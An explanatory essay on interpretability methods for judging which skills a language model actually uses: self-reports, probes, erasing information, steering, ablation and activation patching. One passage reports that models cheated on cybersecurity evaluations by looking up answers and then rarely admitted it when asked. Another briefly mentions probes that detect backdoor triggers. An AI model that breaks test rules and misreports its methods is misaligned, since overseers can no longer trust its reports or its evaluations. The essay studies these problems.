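Suppose a model answers 400 to 25 × 16 and writes that it regrouped the problem as 100 × 4. To check the report's accuracy, researchers would need to know which method the model used, which is what they hoped to learn from the report. To check grounding, they would have to make the model switch methods without changing the question and see whether its report changed too. The report would fail the internality criterion if the model had already written "25 × 4 = 100" and was only describing its own text, as any reader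 could. The report would also be worthless if the model always named the method textbooks recommend. A later section examines a case in which a model described the school method of addition although its internal computation had worked differently.

Models don't reliably report even shortcuts that are visible in their actions. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes an AISI study that put five leading models through 475 test runs each. All five sometimes used methods the tests didn't allow, such as looking up answers online. When asked, the models named what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time. Some had also written hardly any reasoning at the step where they broke the rules. A model might know it had looked up an answer and not consider that cheating, so the study doesn't show that the models couldn't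 tell what they had done. But someone who relied on their reports would often have credited them with cybersecurity skills they hadn't used.

Siegler could check children's reports about addition against their solution times. The closest equivalent for a model would be to check its report about its skills against its activations.

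## Does finding a skill inside a model show that the model uses it?

Researchers can look for a skill inside a model by training a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's activations. If a probe can read the number 100 from the activations on 25 × 16, the model may have regrouped the problem as 100 × 4. But the model may have computed the 100 without using it, or the probe may have computed it from the 25 and the 16. Researchers have to remove or change a piece of information to find out whether the answer depends on it.

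### What a probe measures

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations distinguish nouns from verbs. The researcher runs the model on many sentences, saves the activations at one layer for each word, and labels the words by hand. The model's weights stay fixed, and only the probe learns. A linear probe computes

score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations for one word, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a single number. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Training adjusts w and b until the score is usually positive for nouns and negative for verbs. With w = (3, 4) and b = 0, a noun with activations (2, 1) scores 10 and a verb with activations (−1, −3) scores −15. In real models, h has hundreds or thousands of entries.

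The probe's accuracy is the share of new words it labels correctly, and it means little without a comparison. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to label names of people, places and other entities, and it was 93.5% accurate. But always giving the most common label would have been 86.1% accurate, because most words aren't part of a name. Their probe for the start of a phrase was less accurate, at 85.1%, but it was a larger improvement over always giving the most common label, which would have been 59.3% accurate.

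High probe accuracy shows that a weighted sum of the activations separates the labels, but not that later layers compute a similar sum. Nor does it measure how important the information is to the model. In an example from *Beyond Decodability* (2026), probes of a speech model identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't show that the model relies more on information about the speaker.

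A probe for a whole skill can be even harder to interpret than a probe for an intermediate result. For example, a probe that identifies problems labelled "multiplication" may be detecting only the × sign.

### A probe can learn the task itself

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's success comes from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by memorising which word has which label.

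A linear probe correctly predicted 97.2% of the real labels and 71.2% of the random ones. A larger probe with a hidden layer correctly predicted 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe could therefore have reached most of its score on the real labels by memorising each word's usual part of speech. Hewitt and Liang recommend probes with a large gap between the two scores, which they call selectivity.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% versus 96.6%), but it was less selective on the first (26.0 points versus 31.4). It is therefore unclear which layer represents parts of speech better.

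Later researchers measured how much effort a probe needs as well as how often it is right. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (Truong, 2026) describes a result by Voita and Titov in which a probe got 97.5% of real labels and 91.9% of random labels right. Describing the random labels using the probe took almost six times as much information, so the real labels were much easier to extract.

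The same problem affects arithmetic. If a model's activations contain 25 and 16, a large enough probe could learn to multiply them. The probe would then output 400 even if the model had done no arithmetic.

### Models hold information they don't need

Even a perfectly selective probe can find information irrelevant to the model's task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version, every training sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the decision.

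Probes could still distinguish past from present tense in these networks' activations with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 80% to 83% for networks trained on the same number of sentences but with a mix of past-tense and present-tense sentences. Much of the tense information came from the networks' initial word representations, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started with random word representations instead, accuracy fell to between 61% and 63%, but it was again about the same whether or not tense had varied in training.

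They also tried an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted a "c" at a random place in half of the strings. The "c" had no bearing on the answer, yet a probe did considerably better than chance at telling whether a string contained one. Networks with smaller internal representations kept less of this information.

Larger and newer models show the same gap between what a probe can read and what affects the output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined cases in which a model had picked the wrong value from about 50 candidates. In one test, a linear probe on the final layer found the right value in 74% of these cases. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the activations for the objects, but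 those activations had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, the activations for the objects did affect the answer, though a probe could read the count from them only weakly.

Probes find some information that models use. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) divided the activations of Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, into separate patterns called features. It ranked the features by how closely they matched a probe for true and false statements, and again by how strongly the model's output responded to them. The two rankings overlapped by only about 12%. Disabling the features near the top of both changed up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for an equal number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

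For some purposes, the information only has to be present in the model. Barez and colleagues' survey of interpretability research describes probes that detected, with an AUC above 0.99, when a hidden trigger had switched a model to harmful behaviour. A detector like this works as long as the activations differ between the two cases, even if it doesn't find the part of them that causes the behaviour.

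### Removing a property from the activations

Amnesic probing, the method Elazar and colleagues introduced, erases a property and measures what happens to the output. They applied it to BERT, with word prediction as the task:

1. Train a linear probe to read the property, such as part of speech.
2. Remove the direction the probe uses from the activations. Train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and continue until no linear probe does better than always giving the most common label.
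3. Let the model predict words from the altered activations and compare its accuracy with the original.
4. Remove the same number of random directions from the original activations and measure accuracy again, since any large deletion does some damage.
5. Add the correct labels back to the altered activations, retrain the output step, and check whether accuracy recovers.

The formula for removing one direction is

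h′ = h − ((h · w) / (w · w)) w

For the noun above, h = (2, 1) and w = (3, 4), so h · w = 10 and w · w = 25. Subtracting 0.4 × (3, 4) = (1.2, 1.6) from h leaves (0.8, −0.6). For the verb, h · w = −15, and subtracting −0.6 × (3, 4) from (−1, −3) also leaves (0.8, −0.6). Both words now score 0 on the probe. Their activations differed only along w, so they are now identical and can't be used to distinguish the two words.

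Removing one probe's direction usually doesn't remove all the information about a property. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example in which the activations store the same property twice. Suppose nouns have activations (1, 1) and verbs (−1, −1), and the probe reads only the first number. Removing its direction leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which a new probe can separate by the second number. If the rest of the model also reads only the first number, its accuracy collapses even though the activations still contain the information. If it reads only the second, its accuracy doesn't change, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need the property.

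Jiang found this problem in small networks that had to keep track of something, such as whether they had seen an odd or even number of ones. After Jiang removed one direction, new probes were about as accurate as the old ones in every case Jiang checked. On two of the tasks, the networks lost at most 4.9% of their accuracy after this removal. After repeated removals, they lost between 78% and 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten combinations of network type and task. They lost at most 4% when Jiang removed the same number of random directions.

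### What BERT's word predictions depended on

Elazar and colleagues had used repeated removal from the start. BERT's unaltered accuracy was 94%, and the other results, in percent except for the number of directions, were:

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | BERT's accuracy, random directions removed | BERT's accuracy, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
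| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Names | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, but removing that information didn't hurt BERT's predictions. Grammatical role had the lowest probe accuracy of the six properties, yet removing it hurt predictions the most. Across all six, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero. Six properties are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the phrase boundary result shows that a property can be easy to detect without measurably affecting the model's predictions.

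BERT may still have used phrase boundaries in an earlier layer. The table describes removal from the last layer, where information could remain readable after BERT had used it. The task was also unusually easy, because the input included the word BERT had to name. When Elazar and colleagues hid that word, BERT's accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered it to 56.9%, and removing information about where they end lowered it to 56.2%. These drops are small, but slightly larger than the ones from removing random directions.

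The result for grammatical role is weaker evidence than it looks. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions destroys nearly all the information in them, and removing random directions did almost as much damage. Adding the correct roles back restored accuracy only to 73.8%, so the procedure had also removed other useful information. In the experiment with 12 parts of speech, adding the correct ones back restored accuracy fully.

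In 2025, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three of the properties with two gentler methods. Mean projection takes the average activation for each label, subtracts the average for all other words, and removes the resulting direction. It needs only one direction per label, or 12 to 45 in all. LEACE removes equally few and comes with a mathematical guarantee that no linear information about the property remains. In each cell below, the first number is BERT's accuracy in percent after removal of the property, and the second is its accuracy after removal of equally many random directions:

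| Property | Repeated removal | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 8.7 / 4.7 | 79.5 / 94.0 | 86.8 / 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 14.6 / 4.9 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 71.0 / 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 73.0 / 90.2 | 86.9 / 94.1 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the old method, random removal now did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the results no longer showed that BERT depended on those two. With the new methods, targeted removal always did more damage than random removal, and adding the labels back restored accuracy to about 97%. This is better evidence that BERT uses all three properties, though much less heavily than the 2020 figures suggested. Grammatical role had shown the largest drop in 2020, but with either new method, the 45 parts of speech mattered at least about twice as much as grammatical role.

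Dobrzeniecka and colleagues didn't repeat the tests for names and phrase boundaries, partly because they lacked the data. Their study therefore doesn't show whether probe accuracy would correspond to importance under the better methods.

These methods can also remove information that is only correlated with a property. For example, common words are more often articles or prepositions than nouns, so erasing part of speech could also erase some information about word frequency. Restoring the part-of-speech labels doesn't fully rule this out, because the retrained output step may use them to compensate for the loss of other information.

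If accuracy stays the same after the removal, the model may still use the property in a form that a linear probe can't read. In one of Jiang's networks, a new probe did no better than chance after 23 directions were removed, but the network still solved its task as well as before. The information may have survived in a nonlinear form, or the network may have had another way to reach the answer. A drop in accuracy much larger than random removal causes is fairly good evidence that the model uses the property, while the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't.

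### Skills taken from the model's own activations

Probing starts with a property that people have named. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* (2026) proposes starting with the activations and naming the skills afterwards. Kang, Dabas and colleagues ran two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 3B, on the same 50,000 solutions to mathematics problems. For each token, they joined the activations from all layers into one list, then averaged these lists over the solution, so that each solution became a single point.

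They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the points are most spread out, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. GPT-5 read the solutions at the two ends of each direction and described how they differed. It named the first three directions as follows:

| Direction | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Symbolic calculus derivations vs conceptual discrete reasoning | Combinatorial strategy proofs vs symbolic calculus computations |
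| 2 | Elementary numeric computation vs advanced theoretical analysis | Elementary numeric computation vs abstract theorem reasoning |
| 3 | Short arithmetic answers vs long rigorous proofs | Abstract proof arguments vs concrete numeric and geometry problems |

The order of a direction's two ends is arbitrary. Calculus is at one end of the first direction in both models, but the opposite ends differ, and Kang and colleagues conclude that each model organises the material in its own way. But the second directions look much alike. Kang and colleagues also write that Llama has a direction separating rigorous from speculative reasoning and that Qwen has no clear counterpart, but that direction was Llama's eighth, and they list only five for Qwen. A firmer test would compare how the two models rank the same solutions.

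The directions were useful for choosing training data. Kang and colleagues sorted the 50,000 solutions along a direction and trained Llama on the half nearest one end. With the best choice, Llama solved 49.3% of the 500 mathematics problems in MATH-500, compared with 41.4% after training on a random half. Qwen, trained on 10,000 solutions, reached 60.8%, compared with 50.0% for a random selection and 59.0% for a dataset built around human-defined skills.

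It is less clear that the directions work because they capture skills. The best data for Llama came from one end of a direction, which GPT-5 had labelled "speculative, ad hoc reasoning", and that doesn't sound like a skill worth teaching. For Llama's ninth direction, both halves of the pool beat the random selection on MATH-500, so the benefit can't come simply from having more of one kind of reasoning and less of the other. And when Kang and colleagues chose Qwen's data with Llama's directions, the results were about as good as with Qwen's own. The directions may therefore reflect some property of the solutions that both models represent.

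They also used the directions for steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while a model writes its answer. Steering Llama towards the calculus end of its first direction raised the share of problems it solved at least once in eight tries from 71.0% to 75.8%. But steering towards the opposite end also raised that share, to as much as 74.2%.

### Changing a model and explaining an answer

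These directions don't show which skills a model used on a particular problem. The activations came from Llama and Qwen processing solutions that other models, such as DeepSeek-R1, had written. Averaging over a whole solution also mixes the step where a skill might matter with thousands of other tokens. Principal component analysis finds whatever varies most across the solutions, which could be their subject or length.

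Steering changes a model's output by creating a new computation. If a teacher tells a pupil to regroup 25 × 16 and the pupil gets 100 × 4, the teacher learns that the pupil can regroup, but the pupil may have used long multiplication before that. Similarly, if adding a direction to a model's activations makes it regroup, the model has that skill under those conditions, but its earlier answer may not have depended on it.

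The added direction may also work differently from anything that normally happens in the model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested directions meant to make a model perform a particular task and found that they were much larger than the model's natural changes in activation. In a Llama model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.82 on a normalised scale, while four other directions of equal size had effects between −0.32 and 0.09. In a Qwen model, the intended direction had an effect of 0.54, but three comparison directions had slightly larger effects, from 0.61 to 0.67. Successful steering in the Qwen model was therefore not evidence that the direction represented the intended task.

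### Do the skills a model uses need human names?

A model can use a skill that people have no word for. If a model relies on one procedure for some multiplication problems and some questions about dates, that procedure is a skill it uses, even if no teacher would group those tasks together.

A skill that people give one name can also matter to a model much more in some cases than in others. Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 parts of speech from BERT's representations and hid the word it had to predict. Accuracy fell from 78.0% to 4.3% on conjunctions and from 82.3% to 16.6% on determiners such as "the". In one sentence, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate". On nouns, accuracy fell only from 42.9% to 34.3%, and removing random information instead also produced about half of that drop. BERT uses part of speech on average, but it relies on it much more to predict "and" than to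 predict most nouns.

Some human categories show up in the activations. When Kang and colleagues labelled solutions by subject, number theory and calculus separated fairly well along the second direction, but the subjects overlapped along the first and strongest direction.

To tell whether a model used the skill a problem requires, researchers have to connect the human description of the skill with the model's computation. They can do this by looking at what a step does instead of what people call it. For example, a model that computes 25 × 16 by regrouping it as (25 × 4) × 4 must represent the intermediate value 100 in some form, and its answer must depend on that value. The same activations may also represent other things.

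But the translation between the two has to be simple. Barez and colleagues cite a finding that a sufficiently complex translation can match almost any algorithm to a neural network, even an untrained one with random weights. The translation itself can carry out the algorithm, which is the problem Hewitt and Liang found with large probes. A researcher who suspects regrouping should therefore specify in advance which activations represent the 100 and what should happen when they change. For example, changing the 100 to 110 should change the model's answer to 440.

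## What does disabling part of a model show about the skills it uses?

Researchers can disable part of a model by setting some of its weights to zero, rather than erasing a property from its activations. They then check which tests the model does worse on. If a model does much worse on a mathematics test without the weights that matter most for arithmetic, it probably used arithmetic on that test. But this reasoning works only if those weights were used only for arithmetic. If the model's accuracy hardly changes, another part of the model may be doing the arithmetic instead.

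### Benchmark Profiling

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, used this approach to find out which abilities ten popular benchmarks draw on. They defined ten abilities, including quantitative reasoning, deductive reasoning, long-term knowledge and "contextual recall", which means finding details in a passage. For each ability, they followed four steps:

1. Have o4-mini, an OpenAI model, write 2,000 four-choice questions that test the ability. One example for quantitative reasoning asks how many apples Alice has if she starts with 5, gives away 2 and buys 3.
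2. Estimate how much each weight of the model under study matters for these questions.
3. Set the top 1.024% of the MLP weights to zero. In a model with 8 billion parameters, that is tens of millions of weights.
4. Run the original and the damaged model on each benchmark and compare their accuracy.

The estimate in the second step is

importance = |∂L/∂θ × θ|

Here θ is the weight, L measures the model's error on the questions, and ∂L/∂θ is how fast L changes when the weight changes. If a weight is 0.5 and ∂L/∂θ is 0.02, its importance is 0.01. This is roughly how much L would change if the weight were set to zero and everything else stayed the same. The absolute value bars remove the sign, so a weight can also rank high because the model would do better without it.

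The result for each ability and benchmark is an Ability Impact Score:

score = (P − P_ablated) / (P − P_chance)

P is the original model's accuracy, P_ablated is the damaged model's accuracy, and P_chance is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 1 means the damaged model does no better than guessing, and 0 means the damage made no difference. Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, had an accuracy of 0.773 on the GSM8K word problems, and 0.7422 after losing its quantitative-reasoning weights. Guessing doesn't work on GSM8K, so P_chance is 0 and the score is 0.0308/0.773, or about 0.04.

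The paper's full table of scores lists 0.0598 for this case, which is close to the formula's result with a chance level of 0.25, the right level for a four-choice test. Using 0.25 by mistake would raise all the GSM8K scores by the same factor and leave their order unchanged. On NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, the score for contextual recall is 0.33 when calculated from the published accuracies, but the table lists 0.088. A different chance level can't explain that gap, so the sizes of the scores in the table may be unreliable.

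### Which abilities mattered for which benchmark

Five of the benchmarks have an obvious counterpart among the ten abilities. The table shows how Llama's score for that ability ranked among the ten:

| Benchmark | Expected ability | Score | Rank | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | joint 6th | Long-term knowledge, 0.091 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | 5th | Temporal and commonsense reasoning, 0.033 each |
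| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | 2nd | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense reasoning | 0.026 | joint 9th | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
| NQ-Open | Long-term knowledge | 0.086 | 4th | Spatial reasoning, 0.094 |

The expected ability didn't come first on any of them. On GSM8K, understanding the relationships between people or things in a passage came second, with 0.087. Kim and colleagues conclude that labels such as "math" and "logic" don't properly describe what benchmarks measure.

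That may be true, but the table would look much the same if the labels were correct and the method had picked the wrong weights. It seems more plausible that the "commonsense" weights mostly do something else than that commonsense reasoning matters less to CommonsenseQA than almost any other skill.

For the questions used to choose the weights, ten volunteers picked the intended ability 92.2% of the time, which supports the questions' labels. Checking the choice of weights would require testing each damaged model on new questions for all ten abilities. Removing the quantitative weights should reduce performance on quantitative questions much more than on the other nine kinds. Kim and colleagues say that removing 1.024% of the weights gave a clear, ability-specific signal in preliminary tests, but they don't report these results.

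A few scores were negative, meaning the damaged model did better. Kim and colleagues suggest that irrelevant abilities can hurt performance, for instance when outside knowledge leads a model to a wrong answer on a logic question. They put the improvement on LogiQA at one to two percentage points. But the lowest score in their table is −0.0098, which on a four-choice test is an improvement of at most about 0.7 points. The negative scores on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, amount to less than 0.1 points. Both improvements are small enough that they may well be due to chance.

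### Does the score describe the benchmark or the model?

Kim and colleagues use their scores to describe both the skills a benchmark "actually demands" and the skills a model "actually employs". If the scores described the benchmark's demands, different models should have similar profiles. So they repeated the analysis with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B and compared the three models' profiles on each benchmark. Similarity ranged from 0.53 to 0.89, with a mean of 0.64, where 1 means identical profiles. They conclude that the models are broadly consistent because every value is above 0.5.

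However, unrelated profiles can score well above 0.5. Suppose one model's scores for the ten abilities are proportional to 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, and another model has the same scores in reverse order. The formula still gives a similarity of about 0.64 (with logarithms to base 2). Real scores are less evenly spaced, so this isn't an exact cut-off, but a mean of 0.64 is poor evidence of agreement. A better comparison would be to shuffle the ability names in one model's profile and see how far the similarity falls.

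It is therefore safer to read a profile as a description of one model. Even close agreement between models' profiles wouldn't prove that a benchmark requires certain skills, because models trained on similar text could use the same shortcut.

A score also covers a whole benchmark rather than a single question. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so the drop from 0.773 to 0.7422 means 41 fewer correct answers. The damaged model may have missed 41 questions that the original got right, or it may have missed 100 of those and correctly answered 59 that the original got wrong. It still answered 979 questions correctly, and we can't tell from the score whether the original model had used the missing weights on any of them.

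### Damage to something many skills share

If the weights that matter for multiplication also help a model read numbers or keep track of a question, removing them will make it look as if the model has lost the skill of multiplying. Similarly, a pupil who loses her glasses will do badly on a multiplication test even though she still knows how to multiply.

Benchmark Profiling reports signs of this. Removing Llama's quantitative weights lowered its accuracy on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, from 17.9% to 13.6%. That is a loss of nearly a quarter of its correct answers, compared with only 4% on mathematical word problems. Removing the contextual-recall weights reduced its correct answers on NQ-Open by a third, although the questions don't come with a passage to recall anything from.

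All ten sets of questions were in English and had four answer options, so weights that help a model read such a question or pick an option could rank high for every ability. The ten damaged models would then be missing many of the same weights. Kim and colleagues consider mild overlap between abilities "expected and even desirable", since human abilities also overlap. They report distinct clusters of weights but don't say how many weights the ten abilities have in common.

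They also don't compare their results with removing an equal number of random weights, the kind of control that amnesic probing includes. Even that control might be too easy to pass. Most weights matter little for anything, so removing a random set would probably do less damage than removing weights chosen for their importance, whatever those weights do. A more informative control would remove the weights that matter most for ordinary text unrelated to any of the ten abilities.

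On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, all ten scores were between 0.092 and 0.132. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that programming draws on many abilities. But general damage to the model would also produce ten similar scores, and it would reduce performance most on tests where one mistake can ruin an answer. The other scores also fit this pattern. None of the six multiple-choice benchmarks had a score above 0.07, but all four benchmarks where the model had to write its own answer had at least one above 0.09.

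One of the paper's examples shows how hard it can be to tell what a damaged model has lost. Charisma works 8 hours a day and walks for 5 minutes every hour, and the question is how many minutes she walks in 5 days. The original model correctly answered 200. A damaged model turned the 8 hours into 480 minutes, multiplied by 5 to get 2,400 minutes a day, and answered 12,000 for the 5 days. Its multiplication was correct, but it treated 5 minutes per hour as 5 minutes per minute.

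Kim and colleagues left the attention weights alone because removing them did far more general damage. When they removed the top 1.024% of all weights for quantitative reasoning, accuracy on GSM8K fell to 9%, and in the example they give, the model kept repeating the same calculations. Models that lost only MLP weights still wrote fluently, which shows that the damage was milder, but it could still have affected more than one skill.

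### Two routes to the same answer

Disabling a part can also make a skill look unused when the model did use it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains this with an example from philosophy. Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and both rocks hit it at the same moment. If either of them hadn't thrown, the other's rock would still have broken the bottle. Testing one rock at a time would therefore suggest that neither broke it.

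A model might both work out 25 × 16 by regrouping and recall the answer, with either route enough to produce 400. If a researcher disables only one route, the model still answers 400, so that route looks unused. The researcher has to disable both to see the answer change.

The definition of an employed skill requires the output to depend on the skill. This requirement is awkward when either of two routes can produce the answer, because the answer then depends on the pair but on neither route alone. It seems reasonable to count a route as used if it ran in the original computation and the answer depends on it once the other route is disabled.

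Mueller distinguishes this case from one in which Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's would have broken the bottle only if hers had missed. In a model, the second route would then be a backup, a skill the model has but didn't use on this problem. Disabling the first route leaves the answer at 400 in both cases, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to check whether the second route was already active in the undamaged model.

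In 2024, Mueller noted that nobody had yet shown two causes of the first kind at work in a large language model, and that causes usually add up, so that each has some visible effect. Later, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for redundant connections in GPT-2 small, an early language model. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They sorted the connections between the model's parts into three types:

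| Type | What the receiving part needs | Remove one connection | Remove two |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All its inputs | Large effect | About the same effect |
| OR | Any one of its inputs | Little effect | The effect can disappear entirely |
| ADDER | The sum of its inputs | Some effect | A much larger effect |

The connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from parts with the same function, while AND gates usually combined different functions. So some redundancy exists, at least in a small model. But Chen and colleagues' test doesn't distinguish routes that run at the same time from backups that start only when needed.

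Methods that estimate importance from gradients, such as Benchmark Profiling, have trouble with OR gates. Suppose the model answers 400 whenever the evidence for it reaches 5, and each of the two routes contributes 10. A slight change in either route doesn't affect the answer, so the gradient is zero and both routes get an importance of zero. According to Chen and colleagues, gradient methods that look for connections whose removal matters miss every connection of an OR gate. They studied connections between parts of a small model, whereas Benchmark Profiling ranked single weights in a much larger one, so the problem may be less severe for Benchmark Profiling. Still, the weights for a skill that a model carries out in two ways may never be selected for removal.

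Disabling every combination of parts is impractical because there are far too many. Mueller suggests also activating a part when it is normally inactive and checking whether the behaviour appears. In the 25 × 16 example, either route would pass this test.

### Later layers can compensate for the damage

A model can also change how it computes an answer when part of it is disabled. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, gave a model with 7 billion parameters 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They disabled the attention in one layer at a time, by replacing its output with outputs from other prompts, and measured what the later layers did. In one example, disabling the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more to the answer.

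Some late MLP layers changed differently. They normally lower the score of the most likely word, but they lowered it less after the damage. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost score. McGrath and colleagues therefore warn against concluding that a part is unimportant because disabling it has little effect. They add that more important parts are more likely to withstand such damage.

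Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads in several families of models. They compared what a head itself added to the score of the correct next word with how much that score fell when they disabled the head. If a head adds 0.5 and the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for 0.3.

Part of this repair is a side effect of how models keep their numbers in a normal range. Before the output step, a model divides the residual stream, its running sum, by a measure of the sum's size. Suppose the evidence for the right word is 20 and the size is 10, which gives a score of 2. Removing a head that contributes 2 of that evidence leaves 18, but if the size also falls to 9, the score is still 2. This rescaling doesn't require a spare copy of the skill, and Rushing and Nanda estimate that it can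 make up for around 30% of a head's contribution.

A model usually compensates only partly for the loss of a disabled part, so disabling a very important part will still tend to have a visible effect. Comparisons between skills with similar scores are less reliable. On GSM8K, long-term knowledge scored 0.091 and quantitative reasoning 0.060, a difference of about 20 questions. The order could change if the model compensates better for the loss of some weights than others.

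Rushing and Nanda also found that the amount of repair varies a lot from one word to the next, and that the model sometimes overcompensates, giving the right word a higher score than before. This could also explain the negative scores in Benchmark Profiling. The damaged model may have done slightly better on LogiQA because it overcompensated, not because knowledge had been hurting its performance. But Rushing and Nanda disabled attention heads while Kim and colleagues removed MLP weights, so the comparison is only suggestive.

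### Necessary, sufficient and specific

Researchers often describe such results by calling a part of a model "necessary" or "sufficient" for a behaviour. Song, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Low-Resource Language Reasoning via High-Resource Language Feature Transfer*, say exactly what they mean by these words. They wanted to know why models solve fewer mathematics problems in Korean, Thai or Vietnamese than in English. They looked for features, or patterns in the activations, that stood out in correct English solutions but not in failed attempts at the same problems in the other language. They then used three tests:

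- **Sufficient:** activating the features improves reasoning in the other language.
- **Necessary:** suppressing the features makes reasoning in English worse.
- **Specific:** random features, or features they had left out, don't have the same effects.

They tested Gemma-2-9B on 311 mathematics problems. Before any change, it solved 56.91% of them in English. The results, in percent, were:

| Features chosen for | English, chosen suppressed | English, random suppressed | Other language, unchanged | Chosen activated | Random activated |
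|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 54.02 | 55.16 | 48.23 | 49.20 | 47.80 |
| Korean | 50.16 | 55.09 | 49.20 | 52.41 | 46.84 |
| Vietnamese | 52.09 | 55.52 | 48.23 | 51.77 | 52.30 |

The Korean features pass all three tests, and the Thai ones pass by only a few problems. For Vietnamese, activating random features helped slightly more than activating the chosen ones, so the improvement isn't specific to the chosen features. Song and colleagues nevertheless write that the controls failed to reproduce either effect.

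They warn that their terms don't imply necessity or sufficiency in the logical sense, and the Korean results show why. Without the "necessary" features, the model still solved 50.16% of the problems in English, so it can't have needed them for most of the problems it could solve. Activating the "sufficient" features raised the Korean score to 52.41%, closing less than half of the gap with the English score.

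In their survey of interpretability, Barez and colleagues use "necessity" and "sufficiency" for different tests. They measure necessity as the share of performance the model loses when researchers disable a part. For the Korean features, this is 1 − 50.16/56.91, or about 0.12. For the quantitative weights on GSM8K, it is 0.04, the same as the Ability Impact Score, because the chance level is zero. They measure sufficiency by how much performance remains when researchers disable everything except the part. This is much stricter than Song and colleagues' test, in which the rest of the model keeps working.

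Barez and colleagues' test of specificity compares different behaviours:

specificity = effect on the target behaviour / sum of the effects on the target and control behaviours

Specificity is calculated from the size of each effect, regardless of its direction. Removing the quantitative weights lowered Llama's score by 3.1 percentage points on GSM8K and 4.3 on NQ-Open. With NQ-Open as the only control, the specificity is 3.1/7.4, or about 0.42. Equal drops on both benchmarks would have given 0.5, so these weights were no more specific to mathematics than to factual questions.

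Redundancy also affects these tests. Regrouping and recall are each sufficient but not necessary if either can produce 400 alone. When a calculation needs both a remembered product and an addition, neither is sufficient by itself.

A model can also need a part to solve a problem even if the problem doesn't require the skill that part performs, since other solvers may use a different method. And a problem can require a skill even if the model doesn't need any one part to perform it. For example, every solver has to read the numbers, but if a model has two parts that can each do this, disabling just one will have no effect.

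## Can the skills used on one instance be traced?

To find out which skills produced one answer, researchers have to follow the model's computation on that prompt. Disabling part of the model and rerunning a benchmark gives only an average over many questions. Researchers can replace an intermediate result with a different one and check whether the answer changes to match, or map how the model's features influenced each other and the output. These methods have given convincing accounts of some short answers, but they give a clear picture for only a minority of prompts and are hard to apply to solutions thousands of words long.

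### Swapping an intermediate result

Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It may have worked out first that Dallas is in Texas. Researchers can test this with activation patching, which means replacing activations from one run with those from another:

1. Run the model on the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas, and save the activations that represent California.
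2. Run it on the Dallas sentence, and replace the activations that represent Texas with the saved ones.
3. Let the rest of the model finish, and read the answer.

If the answer depends on the state, it should now be "Sacramento". If the model links Dallas directly to Austin, the swap should make little difference. Swapping the state is more informative than erasing it, because erasing Texas could lead to a wrong answer just by damaging the model, but random damage would rarely produce "Sacramento".

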